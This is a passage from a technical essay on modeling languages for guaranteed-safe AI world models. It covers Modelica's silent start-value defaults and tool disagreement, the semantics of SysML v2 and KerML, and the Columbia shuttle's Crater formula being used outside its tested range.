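and since the left side only grows as x grows, there is one possible x at each moment. At least one of the two runs was therefore wrong. The model is hard to solve numerically. About 0.43 seconds in, a small error in y produces a large one in x, and at about 0.95 seconds the rate of change of x becomes infinite. One or both of these moments probably explain the discrepancy.

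Nonlinear equations can also have several solutions, as in

(x − 0.78)(x − 1.57)(x − 3.14) = 0
y = x − 2

Tools usually solve such equations with some form of Newton's method, which starts from a guess, follows the slope at that point to a better guess, and repeats. With no start value, the result was 0.78. A start value near 1.5 led to 1.57, and one near 3 led to 3.14.

Chen and colleagues then replaced x − 3.14 with the equal quantity y − 1.14, and Sysplorer returned 1.57. In this version, Sysplorer starts from an initial value for y instead of x. Starting at y = 0 is the same as starting at x = 2, and from there Newton's method goes to 1.56 and then settles at 1.57. From x = 0, it goes to 0.45 and ends up at 0.78.

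In a large model, a tool starts with guesses for only a few variables, called iteration variables, and computes the others from them. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, so each tool uses its own shortcuts, which can change between versions.

The example also shows why agreement between runs is weak evidence. If the specification were that x must not exceed 2, the runs that gave 0.78 and 1.57 would both satisfy it, but the model wouldn't guarantee it, because 3.14 is also a solution.

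### The same problem in assembled models

This can happen even without odd-looking equations. Chen and colleagues also built a circuit with nine inductors by dragging parts onto a diagram. An inductor is a coil, and its natural state variable is its current. But the currents at a junction must sum to zero, so only four of the nine can be state variables.

Sysplorer picked inductors 6, 7, 8 and 9. OpenModelica, an open-source tool, picked 1, 4, 5 and 8. As a result, the current in inductor 1 starts at 20 amperes in Sysplorer and at 0 in OpenModelica.

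Chen and colleagues say that the circuit may have no physical significance, but it is still a good example of what can go wrong in composition, because no single part contains the error. A default of 0 amperes is harmless for an inductor on its own. If Sysplorer started its four chosen currents at 0, and inductor 1 then had to carry 20 amperes, the nine defaults cannot all be true, so some must be dropped, and the modeler never specified which.

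In *Modelica 3.6*, Olsson, who edits the language specification and works for Dymola's vendor, discusses a more realistic case, a heating system from Modelica's standard library. The model's state variables are four pressures and five temperatures. Each equals between 7 and 13 other variables, each with its own start value. Averaging the start values would not help, because the components default to 15°C while the modeler wants the hot part to start at 80°C.

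Olsson writes that such choices can change the results, or prevent the model from running, when someone moves it to another tool or a new version of the same tool. The same can happen when someone uses the model as a submodel in a larger one. This last case is the most worrying for world models, because composing models relies on each part keeping its meaning inside the larger model.

It is hard to tell how often tools disagree in practice. *Rumoca* (Condie, Woodbury and colleagues, 2026) compared a new Modelica compiler of the same name with OpenModelica on examples from the standard library. The two tools agreed on 102 of the 151 models that both could run and whose results could be compared. Rumoca is young and incomplete, so some of the disagreements are probably its own errors and not ambiguities in the models. But the test for agreement was lenient. A model could pass even if a tenth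 of its variables deviated, and a safety specification might concern one of those variables.

### Writing the tool's choices into the model

Chen and colleagues fix this by having Sysplorer record its choices. After a first run, it adds `fixed=true` to every variable it gave a starting value, and marks the state variables it chose so that other tools will use the same ones. Modelica has no standard way to name iteration variables, so Sysplorer lists them in its own annotations, with starting guesses.

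Other tools ignore those annotations. OpenModelica and the tool vendor Modelon have similar but slightly different ones, and Chen and colleagues want the Modelica Association to standardize them. Tools would then have to follow the annotations first and use their own shortcuts only for whatever the annotations left open.

Their main test was a power-grid model from the OpenIPSL library. Sysplorer and OpenModelica gave completely different results for it, including the power flowing through one of the lines. Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the iteration variables. They couldn't easily control which ones OpenModelica chose, so they listed 19 for the start of the simulation and 18 for the rest, and made Sysplorer use those. Sysplorer's results then matched OpenModelica's over the 15 seconds simulated.

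This is good evidence about the cause of the disagreement in that model, but it is only one model. It also doesn't show that the result the tools now share is correct.

The remedy has the same limitation in the two-equation example. Sysplorer's repaired version fixes y at its default of 0, so every tool that uses this value will start from x = 1 and violate the 0.9 limit. The result is now reproducible, but the starting point is still the tool's arbitrary choice, and it now looks like the modeler's.

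Even with standard annotations, tools would not agree completely. Chen and colleagues list seven remaining differences. Tools interpret error tolerances differently and use different equation solvers and integration methods. They also differ in how they adjust the time step, interpolate between computed points, handle sudden events, and restart afterward. Chen and colleagues still consider it a significant challenge to get results that differ only by rounding errors.

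### Refusing the proof

Guaranteed-safe AI needs world models that can leave starting values unspecified, because nobody knows the exact state of a patient or a power grid. The two-equation model is incomplete, but a verifier can handle this if it treats the unknown start as a set of possibilities.

On that reading, the model stands for all solutions of its equations, one for each x₀. The verifier has to show that

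x₀ + t/4 ≤ 0.9

for every x₀ and for every t from 0 to 2. It can't, because x₀ = 1 is a counterexample, so it refuses the proof. The refusal is correct. It would also be the same for y + x = 1, and after y became u, because none of these changes affects the set of solutions. The choice of state variable has no effect either, since it is only a way of computing solutions.

A good verifier could supply the missing condition on the starting value x₀. The variable x is largest at the end of the two seconds, when it equals x₀ + 0.5, so the specification holds exactly when x₀ is at most 0.4. If engineers know that the real system starts between 0 and 0.3, they can write that range into the model and prove that the specification holds. Otherwise, they now know to measure the real system's starting value.

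So the fault lies in the silent default. In the second Dymola run, the limit of 0.9 holds only because the tool set x to 0, and nothing in the model text supports that. Chen and colleagues don't report whether Dymola displayed a message about it, but a message in a log would not be part of the model anyway. If a verifier received the equations after the tool had added the starting value, it would correctly prove the specification, but only for a starting value that nobody had claimed the real system has.

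A practical objection is that engineers need defaults. Chen and colleagues point out that some models have hundreds or thousands of state variables, and that leaving modelers to fill all the gaps is neither reliable nor feasible. If every missing value could be anything, a verifier would reject nearly every proof about such a model.

A world model can have defaults if they are visible. A tool can propose a value and write it into the model as an assumption, which the proof certificate then lists. Someone can then reject the assumption or replace it with a range. Existing tools already have some of the features this requires, including Sysplorer's rewriting. Olsson also describes an improved log in Dymola that shows which start value the tool chose for a variable, which ones it rejected, and where each came from. For the heater, the log lists the chosen 353.15 kelvin (80°C) above the rejected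 288.15 kelvin (15°C).

### Solvers that nobody has to trust

A set-valued meaning defines the right answer, but a solver still has to compute it. In the model with sin(x)², the initial conditions were complete and the equations allowed only one solution, yet at least one run was wrong. Removing hidden defaults from the language would not prevent solver errors of this kind.

They are harder to find when engineers exchange models as finished programs. Many do this through the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a standard for packaging a model so that other tools can run it. In one common form of FMI, the package must solve its algebraic equations internally. Nahodovic, Heuermann and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an FMI Layered Standard for DAE*, warn that the internal solver then has a hidden state, such as its last guess. The package's output can therefore depend on earlier calls, and people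 may be unable to reproduce it.

This is a serious defect for a verifier, because what a world model allows next must depend only on the current state and the action. If two copies of a package are in the same declared state and get the same input, but respond differently because their solvers started from different guesses, then the declared state is incomplete, and so is any proof that relies on it.

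Nahodovic and colleagues propose an extension that exposes the algebraic equations. The package would output how far each equation is from being satisfied, called its residual, and the importing tool would have to find values that bring the residuals to zero. In their test on a car suspension model, an optimization that failed with the hidden equations succeeded with the exposed ones. They aim to improve simulation and optimization, but the change would also help a checker, which could put a proposed solution into the equations without running the solver that found it.

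Such a check takes little computation, but it doesn't rule out other solutions. Putting x = 1.57 into the cubic equation above gives zero, so 1.57 is a solution. To prove that x never exceeds 2, the checker would also need evidence that the equation has no solution above 2, but it does have one. A residual that is small but not zero is weaker evidence, since it doesn't by itself show that an exact solution is nearby.

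A full certificate for the two-equation model is short. Differentiating x + y = 1 gives der(x) + der(y) = 0, and adding the second equation gives der(x) = 0.25. If x starts at or below 0.4, it is at most 0.9 after two seconds. The checker needs only some algebra and one rule about rates of change. Most large models have no such formula. For some, interval methods can compute a band that provably contains every solution, although the band may become too wide to be useful.

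A Modelica simulation tool requires people to trust much more software than a proof checker does. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines long. *Design proposal of a standardized Base Modelica language* (Kurzbach, Lenord and colleagues), which proposes a simpler form of Modelica, includes the OpenModelica project's estimate that even a minimal simulation environment takes 15 to 20 person-years to build.

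### How far Modelica had come by 2026

The Modelica Association has known about the gaps since at least 2017, when it wrote in that year's edition of the specification that the result of a tool adding initial equations "is not unique and may not be what the user expects." The current edition, *Modelica Language Specification 3.7* (May 2026), lets a tool treat a suggested start value as fixed if it issues a diagnostic message to the user. Tools are no longer supposed to apply such a default silently, but the default still doesn't have to appear in the model.

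The specification also ranks competing start values, putting those set closer to the top of the model ahead of those deep inside its parts. Version 3.6, from 2023, improved the ranking for values that modelers pass down as parameters. But the ranking is a recommendation, so a tool can ignore it and still conform to the standard.

Ranking start values doesn't help with the two-equation model, because neither variable has one. Modelica 3.6 also removed the general start value of 0. Tools now use a fallback that Olsson describes as the value closest to zero within the variable's limits, which for x and y is still 0. It isn't clear that the rule about diagnostics covers x and y, since it is about start values that exist.

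Kurzbach and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal. A tool would first translate a model into Base Modelica, a much smaller language without connections or a hierarchy of parts, and the rules of Base Modelica would define how the model behaves over time. Representatives of four tool vendors worked on the design, which was at version 0.1 in 2023. They did so partly because vendors interpret the Modelica specification inconsistently and have no common format for settling such questions.

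Base Modelica makes much of a model's initialization explicit. A fixed start value becomes an ordinary equation that holds at the initial moment. A start value that is only a suggestion becomes a labeled guess, with its priority written in the text. In Base Modelica, the two-equation model would lack an initial equation, and a verifier could detect this and treat x₀ as unknown.

A simulation tool would still have to fill the gap with its own methods. Kurzbach and colleagues do not specify which guesses a tool uses or how it uses them, because deciding that requires a deeper analysis of the equations than the translation performs. They also expect some information to survive only in vendors' own annotations, which would again make models less portable.

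Three years later, Base Modelica was in use but not finished. OpenModelica (2026) lists fixes to its Base Modelica output and tests in March, and Rumoca can export the format. JuliaCon's *BaseModelica.jl* (2026), an abstract for an August talk, presents a program that imports Base Modelica files into the programming language Julia, and calls the standard "unfinished and evolving." The Modelica Association's announcement, *Release of Modelica Specification 3.7*, highlights better diagnostics and does not mention Base Modelica. The FMI extension was at a similar stage. Its first alpha release, planned for 2026, covers the equations that apply during a simulation but does not yet fully specify how to find the starting values.

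## SysML v2 and the attempt to give system diagrams one meaning

SysML covers hardware, software, information, processes and personnel, which makes it the nearest engineering precedent for a world-model language that has to span many domains. For most of its history, though, it had no precise rule for what its diagrams meant, so engineers who shared a diagram often lacked a common interpretation of it. Modelica tools have a firmer starting point, because two of them work from the same equations even if they compute different numbers from a model.

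### One line, two circuits

Take two copies of the resistor and capacitor from the first section, and let an outside source feed the first copy. An engineer draws each copy as a block and joins the blocks with a line:

```
+---------+          +---------+
| Stage 1 |----------| Stage 2 |
+---------+          +---------+
```

An electrical team could read the line as a wire, so that stage 2 draws current from stage 1. A control team could read it as a signal, so that stage 2 receives the value of stage 1's voltage and draws no current. Suppose both capacitors start uncharged and the source steps up to 24 volts. A tenth of a second later, the capacitor in stage 1 is at 11.7 volts if the line is a wire and 15.2 volts if it is a signal.

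Version 1 of SysML allows both readings. *Automating Physics-Based Reasoning for SysML Model Validation* (2025) describes its connectors as showing the flow of data, power or signals, with or without a direction. *View-Based Modeling of Function Nets* (2014), a paper on car electronics, uses connectors for communication between functions and calls it "extremely helpful" that a diagram type can take on a different semantics. This is convenient within one team, but any other team that receives the diagram also needs to know the convention.

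Requirements had a similar problem. Suppose the model includes the requirement "The capacitor's voltage shall not exceed 25 volts", and the real circuit has the 10-henry coil, so its voltage peaks at 27.9 volts and settles at 24. The design fails if the limit applies at every instant but passes if it applies only to the settled voltage. Software can't determine which reading is correct, because requirements in version 1 are only natural-language text with links to other parts of the model, as Molnár, Graics and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards the Formal Verification of SysML v2 Models*. They also criticize version 1 for imprecise semantics and for diagrams that show the same information but fit together poorly.

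### What version 2 changed

SysML version 1, published in 2007, was a customized form of UML, a language for designing software. *LLM-Assisted Semantic Alignment and Integration in Collaborative Model-Based Systems Engineering* (2025) traces its ambiguities to that origin. In December 2017, the Object Management Group (OMG), the consortium that maintains SysML, requested proposals for a replacement. A formal semantics was then optional, according to OMG's *SysML V2*. OMG approved a beta version in July 2023 and announced the final adoption on July 21, 2025, in *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025). OMG's page for SysML 2.0 (2025) dates the formal standard to September 2025.

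Version 2 has a textual notation as well as diagrams, and a requirement can now contain a formula:

```
requirement def VoltageLimit {
  subject c : Capacitor;
  require constraint { c.voltage <= 25 }
}
```

The `subject` line names what the requirement applies to, and a program can evaluate the constraint, but the formula may not settle the argument about the coil. OMG's public issue list, *Kernel Modeling Language*, has a deferred entry titled "Invariants only hold when evaluated". An invariant is a condition that a model declares to be true. If it holds only when evaluated, a brief peak of 27.9 volts could fall between two evaluations, so a careful modeler still has to state when the limit applies.

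SysML v2 is built on a smaller general-purpose language, the Kernel Modeling Language (KerML). OMG's 2023 beta of the standard, *Kernel Modeling Language (KerML)*, divides the language into three layers. The lowest, called Root, provides only syntax. The Core has a semantics in mathematical logic. The Kernel adds concepts such as connectors and behaviors, which get their meaning from a library that is itself written in KerML and in principle reduces to the Core.

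Here is a short declaration in KerML:

```
classifier Component;
classifier Capacitor specializes Component;
classifier Circuit {
  feature storage[1] : Capacitor;
}
```

In ordinary logic, it amounts to three statements:

∀x (Capacitor(x) → Component(x))
∀x ∀y (storage(x, y) → Circuit(x) ∧ Capacitor(y))
∀x (Circuit(x) → there is exactly one y with storage(x, y))

Every capacitor is a component. Whatever fills the role `storage` is a capacitor that belongs to a circuit. Each circuit has exactly one capacitor in that role. An interpretation assigns real or imagined things to these names, and it is valid if it makes all three statements true. An interpretation with one circuit and one capacitor in the role is valid. If a second capacitor also fills the role in that circuit, the third statement is false and the interpretation is invalid.

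The official semantics is more complicated. It represents the link as a sequence (c, p, k), where the marker p lets a role hold the same thing twice or hold things in order. KerML treats behavior in the same style. A behavior is a class whose members are individual executions, and the library has a relation for one event happening before another.

Companies have been quick to support the new version. In June 2026, OMG's *SysML v2 Tools* listed products from 24 suppliers, including IBM, Siemens and Dassault Systèmes, though some of these products only display or analyze models written in other tools. Siemens calls its modeler fully conformant to the standard. When OMG announced in 2025 that it had adopted the standard, it was still developing the test suite for checking conformance.

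### Agreement, consistency and proof

A formal semantics could help people agree on what a model means, and could let software find contradictions in the model or prove how the modeled system will behave. Progress on these goals has been uneven.

Agreement has come furthest on structure, meaning what parts there are, how many, and of what kind. The three logical statements above leave little room for disagreement. Time and execution are less settled. Molnár and colleagues, some of whom worked on the standard, wrote in 2024 that this part of the semantics was still under development. By June 2026 the KerML issue list had 396 entries. Many concern typing errors or problems that OMG has fixed, but the deferred ones include "Some types not given any semantics", and according to an open one, the language doesn't specify when a tool should evaluate the expression that gives a feature its value.

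Tools also need a shared definition of a well-formed model. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) had four language models each write SysML v2 from 151 descriptions. They ran each result through a conformance checker and fed the errors back for correction, because a SysML model can satisfy the grammar and still fail to load in an industrial tool. A conformance checker is useful, but two tools can accept the same text and still treat it differently.

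Consistency checking works for some kinds of content. For example, Molnár and colleagues' survey describes SysMD, a tool that lets engineers enter quantities as ranges. Suppose a battery weighs 6 to 7 kilograms, a motor weighs 5 to 6, and a requirement limits the total to 10. The total is at least 11, so SysMD can report that no design meets the requirement. Finding no contradiction doesn't prove that a valid design exists, because SysMD computes an overapproximation, and the ranges it returns may include values that no design can have.

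*Chapter 8. Semantics* of sim4edu's online textbook points out that KerML 1 lacks a satisfaction relation, the rule for when an interpretation makes a formula true. Without one, the standard doesn't fully define what it means for a model with constraints to be consistent, so each toolmaker has to supply a definition.

Another deferred entry in the issue list, titled "TransferBefore is unsatisfiable", shows why this matters for safety proofs. TransferBefore is a library concept for passing something from one event to a later one. If the report is right, nothing can meet TransferBefore's conditions, so a model that requires such a transfer has no valid interpretation. Every safety specification then holds, because the model allows no behavior that could violate it. A verifier for world models would therefore have to show that a model allows some behavior before anyone could rely on safety proofs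 about it.

Proof about behavior is the least developed of these uses. Conrad Bock, one of KerML's main authors, told sim4edu that the main purpose of its semantics is to check whether a completed execution conforms to a model. That would suit a runtime monitor, but a guarantee has to cover every execution. For a simplified fragment of KerML, sim4edu defines the missing relation:

M ⊨ S if and only if I ⊨ S for every interpretation I of M

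Here M is the model, S is a statement about it, and ⊨ means "makes true". If M is a world model and S is a safety specification, M ⊨ S is the kind of claim that guaranteed-safe AI needs. The definition doesn't include a method for proving such claims.

Researchers translate part of SysML v2 into another language that already has verification tools. *Combining SysML V2 and BIP to Model and Verify CPS Interactions* notes that SysML has no execution semantics and translates v2 models into BIP, a framework for systems of interacting components. It tests the approach on the coordination of a drone swarm. Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, offers *SAWS²*, a set of plugins that verify models written in "a fragment of SysML v2". To handle larger models, the plugins give each component a contract and analyze the components separately. Another tool in the 2024 survey, MP-Firebird,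 lists every sequence of events that a model allows, up to a chosen number of repetitions.

These proofs are valid, but only for the translated model. Where the standard leaves the meaning of a behavior open, the translator has to choose one. Two translators could choose differently, and a property could then hold in one translation of a diagram and fail in the other. The result would again depend on the tool.

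### Where the physics is

None of the declarations above contains the capacitor's equation. Engineers usually put physical behavior in a separate simulation model, such as one written in Modelica, and link the two by convention. For example, someone decides that `c.voltage` in the SysML requirement is the same quantity as `capacitor.v` in the Modelica text. If a colleague later changes the resistance in one model and forgets the other, the models disagree, but each file is still valid on its own.

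SysML v2 lets engineers attach text in another language to a part of the model. Molnár and colleagues list such text among the annotations that do not contribute to the semantics, so an engineer could attach the right equation, the wrong one or none without changing the model's logical reading.

Automated testing can catch some of the resulting mismatches, though it can't prove that none remain. *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models* (Marley and Ji, 2026) describes a method that runs test cases written in SysML against separate engineering models and returns the results to the SysML model, where people can trace them to requirements. Earlier methods concentrated on performance figures, but this one also covers the order and timing of events and how a system responds in different states. Marley and Ji demonstrated it in two independent sets of tools.

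Bakirtzis, Fleming and Vasilakopoulou (2020), in *Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory*, make the link itself mathematical. Their architecture is a diagram of empty boxes, like the wiring patterns of Libkind and Myers, and behavior fills the boxes. The diagram consists of two functions, one that determines where each box gets its inputs and one that determines which outputs leave the whole system. For the two stages, with source voltage s and capacitor voltages v₁ and v₂, the first function is

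signal: (v₁, v₂, s) ↦ (s, v₁)
wire: (v₁, v₂, s) ↦ (s, v₂, v₁)

If the line is a signal, stage 1 receives s and stage 2 receives v₁. If it is a wire, stage 1 also receives v₂, because the current it loses depends on v₂. Two teams could read the line differently, but the two readings have different formulas, and the engineer has to pick one.

The same diagram then combines the equations in the boxes into equations for the whole system, and the safety contracts on the boxes into a contract for the whole system. An architecture model and a simulation model that both use the diagram necessarily have the same connections, whereas the connections in separate SysML and Modelica files can differ.

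They can still disagree about what is in the boxes, and Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledged that their approach had little tool support.

### Breadth and precision

A modeling language can cover more subjects if each of its constructs applies to more things, but then using a construct implies less. Modelica's `connect` is for physical parts, so it can imply that voltages are equal and currents sum to zero. A general connector in KerML could stand for a wire, a data link or the relation between a pilot and an aircraft, so it can imply little more than that the things at its ends are linked. A verifier can't prove anything about voltage from that alone.

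The designers respond by keeping the core small and adding the rest in libraries. An electrical library could define a special kind of connector with Modelica's two rules, which people who don't need them could ignore. Because a specialized type is logically a subset of the general one, every electrical connector would still be a connector, and anything proved about all connectors would still apply to it.

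This works if the core can express the rules that a discipline needs. *A Model-Centric DevOps Architecture for DEVS-Based Digital Twin Simulation Services* (2026) describes a case where it can't. DEVS is a formalism for systems that change state at discrete events. One of its basic elements is the time advance, which is how long a system stays in a state before it changes on its own. SysML v2 doesn't define this. A library could store it as metadata, but engineers would still need a separate program to turn the model into DEVS and check that it is well formed. For example, a model of a cold store's compressor could include the number of minutes between cycles, but only the separate program would determine what that number means.

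Generality has also made the core harder to reason about. Because KerML lets features have their own features and lets roles hold ordered or repeated values, the official meaning of `Capacitor` is a set of sequences. The logical reading above simplifies this to a plain set of capacitors. sim4edu objects that the semantics loses much of its intuitive appeal by using sequences. It could define when a model guarantees a statement for its simplified fragment, which leaves out those options and uses ordinary sets.

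A small core with extensions therefore avoids the loss only for disciplines whose rules people can write as conditions in the core's logic. ARIA's planned common language, which is meant to cover everything from Petri nets to differential equations, would have to meet this requirement for each kind of model it includes.

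## The Columbia shuttle and a damage model used outside its range

A common language should be able to express the conditions in which people have tested each model, whatever its kind. Without such limits, engineers can misapply even a formula whose meaning nobody disputes. In January 2003, engineers working for the US space agency NASA used a formula called Crater to estimate how badly a piece of foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia. The foam was about 400 times larger than any piece in Crater's tests. The engineers concluded that the shuttle could return safely, but it broke up during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

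### What Crater predicted

About 82 seconds after liftoff, the foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Engineers at the contractor Boeing turned to Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will cut into the tiles that protect the shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) gives the formula, here with slightly different letters:

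p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ^0.27 · (u − u*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρₜ^(1/6))

The depth of the damage is p. The debris has length L, diameter d and density ρ. Its speed at right angles to the tile is u, and u* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. The tile has strength S and density ρₜ. The number 0.0195 comes from experiments.

Engineers devised the original equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids and later adapted it to the shuttle's tiles. They compared it with tests using ice and foam, but no test piece was larger than 3 cubic inches (about 50 milliliters), and each test targeted a single tile. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed such debris could hit the shuttle. The board's best estimate for the foam that hit Columbia is 1,200 cubic inches, or about 20 liters. At the time, the engineers' largest estimate was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the largest test piece.

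The formula works the same way inside and outside the tested range. At the same density and speed, it gives a depth about six times as great for a piece 20 inches long and 6 inches across as for a piece 3 inches long and 1 inch across. For Columbia, Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of a tile, which would have exposed the aluminum frame to the heat of re-entry.

### How engineers and managers used the prediction

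The engineers discounted this alarming result for two reasons. In the calibration tests, Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred, so they considered it conservative. The formula also leaves out the tile's dense lower layer, which is much stronger than the material above it, and they judged that the damage would stop at that layer.

A conservative model is a bit like a sound abstraction, because if the real damage is never worse than the predicted damage, a prediction of safety also holds for the real shuttle. But the tests supported calling Crater conservative only for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers used those tests to correct a prediction far outside the tested range, where, according to the board, Crater's precision is unknown.

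Crater was also one submodel in a chain. Other analyses estimated where the foam had hit, and engineers used the predicted damage in thermal and structural models to work out whether the wing would survive. In the last case they analyzed, a strike near the landing gear door, they assumed a gouge down to the dense layer. The thermal analysis predicted no burn-through, but this depended on the judgment about the dense layer as well as on the thermal equations.

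The engineers did report that they had used Crater outside its range. The last line of a briefing slide, reproduced by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, compares the foam's volume of 1,920 cubic inches with 3 cubic inches in the tests. But the slide's title is about "conservatism". A manager then summarized the briefing for the team in charge of the mission. He or she mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size, but not that the foam was far larger than the pieces in Crater's tests.

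Crater predicted damage to the wing's tiles, but the part that failed was the leading edge, which was made of carbon panels. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* reports the board's conclusion that heat entered through panel 8 on the left wing. In the board's impact tests, foam made a 16-by-17-inch hole.

The engineers had a similar formula for these panels. It had been calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders of about 2 cubic inches, and it predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. One of the 15 possible strikes they considered hit the leading edge, at 21 degrees. They discounted this result too, because foam is less dense than ice. But by the board's figures for size and density, the foam weighed about 1.7 pounds, more than twenty times as much as each ice cylinder.

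The accident therefore doesn't show whether Crater's figure for the tiles was accurate. In both cases a formula gave an alarming result, and engineers replaced it with a reassuring one that no tests supported. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and did not consult Boeing's more experienced team in California. Managers turned down requests for images of the wing, leaving the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. A verifier reverses the burden of proof, because it certifies a system only once it has a proof of safety.

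### Writing the range down

A validity domain can be a condition that a program checks. The board's report lists these ranges for the quantities in Crater's equation:

| Quantity | Crater's range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

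A program could compare the numbers and reject the calculation because of the diameter. But these ranges are still too wide. A piece of foam 2 inches across and 40 inches long would pass all four checks if its speed and density were in range, but its volume would be about 126 cubic inches, 42 times that of the largest test piece. To match the evidence, the condition would also have to limit the volume to 3 cubic inches and require that the debris hit only one tile.

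In a composite model, each submodel i has a condition Vᵢ on its own variables zᵢ. A proof that the composite meets its safety specification is a proof about the equations, so the verifier needs a second result:

for every trajectory, every time t and every i, Vᵢ(zᵢ(t)) is true

A trajectory is one possible course of events in the composite model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose putting the boundary into the specification, so the verifier would also have to prove this.

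The circuit from the first section shows why checking each part alone isn't enough. This time, the model includes the 10-henry coil. Part 1 is a supply that steps from 0 to 24 volts, in series with the 100-ohm resistor and the coil. Suppose tests support its equations for currents i up to 0.3 amperes in either direction. Part 2 is the capacitor, and tests support its equation for voltages v up to 25 volts.

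V₁: |i| ≤ 0.3
V₂: |v| ≤ 25

Each part stays in range on its own. If an engineer short-circuits part 1, the current climbs to 24/100 = 0.24 amperes. If an engineer charges the capacitor from a plain 24-volt supply through a resistor, it reaches 24 volts. Connecting the two parts gives

0.01 v″ + 0.1 v′ + v = 24

where v′ is the rate of change of v, and v″ is the rate of change of v′. The current peaks at 0.13 amperes, so V₁ holds. But v overshoots to 27.9 volts, as in the first section, so V₂ fails. Even the 27.9 is unreliable, because it comes from using the capacitor's equation above 25 volts, where nobody has tested it.

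A verifier that must prove V₂ would therefore reject this design. If engineers reduce the supply to 21 volts, the voltage peaks at 24.4 and both conditions hold.

A model can be used to prove that a system stays where the model is reliable if the system starts inside that range and the proof leaves a margin for error. This isn't circular, because the equations describe the real circuit to within their tested accuracy until it leaves the range. If they are accurate to half a volt and the voltage they predict never exceeds 24.4 volts, the real voltage stays at or below 24.9 and never reaches the boundary. The equations must be that accurate for the connected circuit, however, and tests of the separate parts don't establish this.

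### What conditions on the parts can miss

Small errors in the parts can produce a large error in the whole. Suppose two amplifiers form a loop, and tests show that each multiplies a signal by 0.95, to within 5 percent. After one trip around the loop, the signal is 0.95² = 0.9025 times as strong. The total over all trips is 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10 times the original signal. If each amplifier is actually 5 percent stronger, the total is about 200 times. Both amplifiers are within their tested accuracy, but the prediction for the loop is wrong by a factor of nearly 20.

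Connecting parts can also create effects that tests of single parts miss. The shuttle's tiles sit side by side, so a 20-inch piece of foam can hit several at once. Crater's tests on single tiles can't show whether damage to one tile makes its neighbors easier to break. A condition on the foam's size and speed wouldn't cover such an effect either.

*A Verification Framework for Component-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) formally defines a composition as valid if and only if its simulation as a whole is close to that of a perfect model, meaning one that matches perfect observations of the real system. The definition is reasonable, but nobody has a perfect model to compare with. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), which is about linking models from different fields, more practically recommends that modelers examine the coupled models together as well as separately, including how errors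 spread from one field to another.

Each connection needs its own validity condition, based on tests of the connected parts. NASA's handbook for modelers (2026) similarly recommends testing the interactions between submodels. It also recommends validating models in stages as engineers assemble the real system, because the finished system has many complex interactions. Such tests can still miss a phenomenon that none of the models includes, as power-grid operators have found during real disturbances.

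### Range checks in Modelica and at NASA

Modelica already lets a modeler give a variable a minimum and a maximum, or write a condition as an assertion:

```
model RatedCapacitor
  extends Capacitor;
equation
  assert(abs(v) <= 25, "Voltage outside tested range");
end RatedCapacitor;
```

If the voltage passes 25 volts, the simulation fails with this message. The modeler can choose a warning instead, which suits a model that becomes less accurate gradually. Modelica's standard library uses assertions to require, for example, a temperature between 200 and 6,000 kelvin in its ideal-gas models.

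A simulation checks an assertion only for the current run. But a verifier could collect the assertions from all the parts, use them as the conditions Vᵢ, and try to prove that no trajectory violates any of them. The assertion above doesn't record which tests support the 25-volt figure, so a person still has to judge whether that figure is right.

NASA's handbook recommends checks like these for any condition that could invalidate a model's results, such as an input outside the range of a lookup table. It also lets developers leave the checks out of the compiled program when the model has to run fast. A proof that the model stays in range would avoid this trade-off, because the verifier would do the checking before the model runs.

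NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) covers how people use models. NASA first approved it in 2008, after an interim version in 2006, and took the Columbia findings into account in writing it. The standard requires a record of each model's "domain of validation", the region in which its results agree acceptably with real data, and a separate record of the limits beyond which the model does not work at all. Engineers applied Crater to Columbia's foam outside the domain of validation, but the formula still returned a number.

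The standard permits such use, but engineers must attach a warning to the results. The warning must give the type of limit they exceeded, by how much, and what this means for the results. Software could have filled in the first two items for Crater, because the diameter was three times the upper limit and the volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. The third item calls for the kind of judgment that went wrong in 2003. Still, the warning would have been explicit, and the standard requires engineers to pass such warnings on to decision makers, along with the analysts' qualifications.

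The standard is an incomplete safeguard because it makes engineers assess a model's credibility but doesn't set a minimum level. According to NASA's handbook, it is also binding only when a program or other NASA organization explicitly adopts it, though NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions.

### Validity that software can read

Researchers have proposed a fuller record called a validity frame. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (2023) traces it to the "experimental frames" that Bernard Zeigler introduced in the 1980s. A validity frame gives the range in which a model is valid for particular properties, along with data and procedures for checking this. It also lists influencing factors, which are features of the surroundings that the model doesn't control but that can affect its behavior or validity. For the capacitor, room temperature might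 be one. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) applies the related idea of a validity domain to choosing simulation models for tests of automated driving.

A verifier could use the ranges in a frame directly, but people still have to decide which factors to list and how accurate the model needs to be for its purpose. Much of the information is not yet in a form that software can use. *A Multi-Viewpoint Modeling Framework for Digital Twin Integration and Reuse* (2026) observes that people often document a model's validation status informally or outside the model, so judging its quality still depends largely on experts. The paper calls for rules that software can check across the different descriptions of a system.

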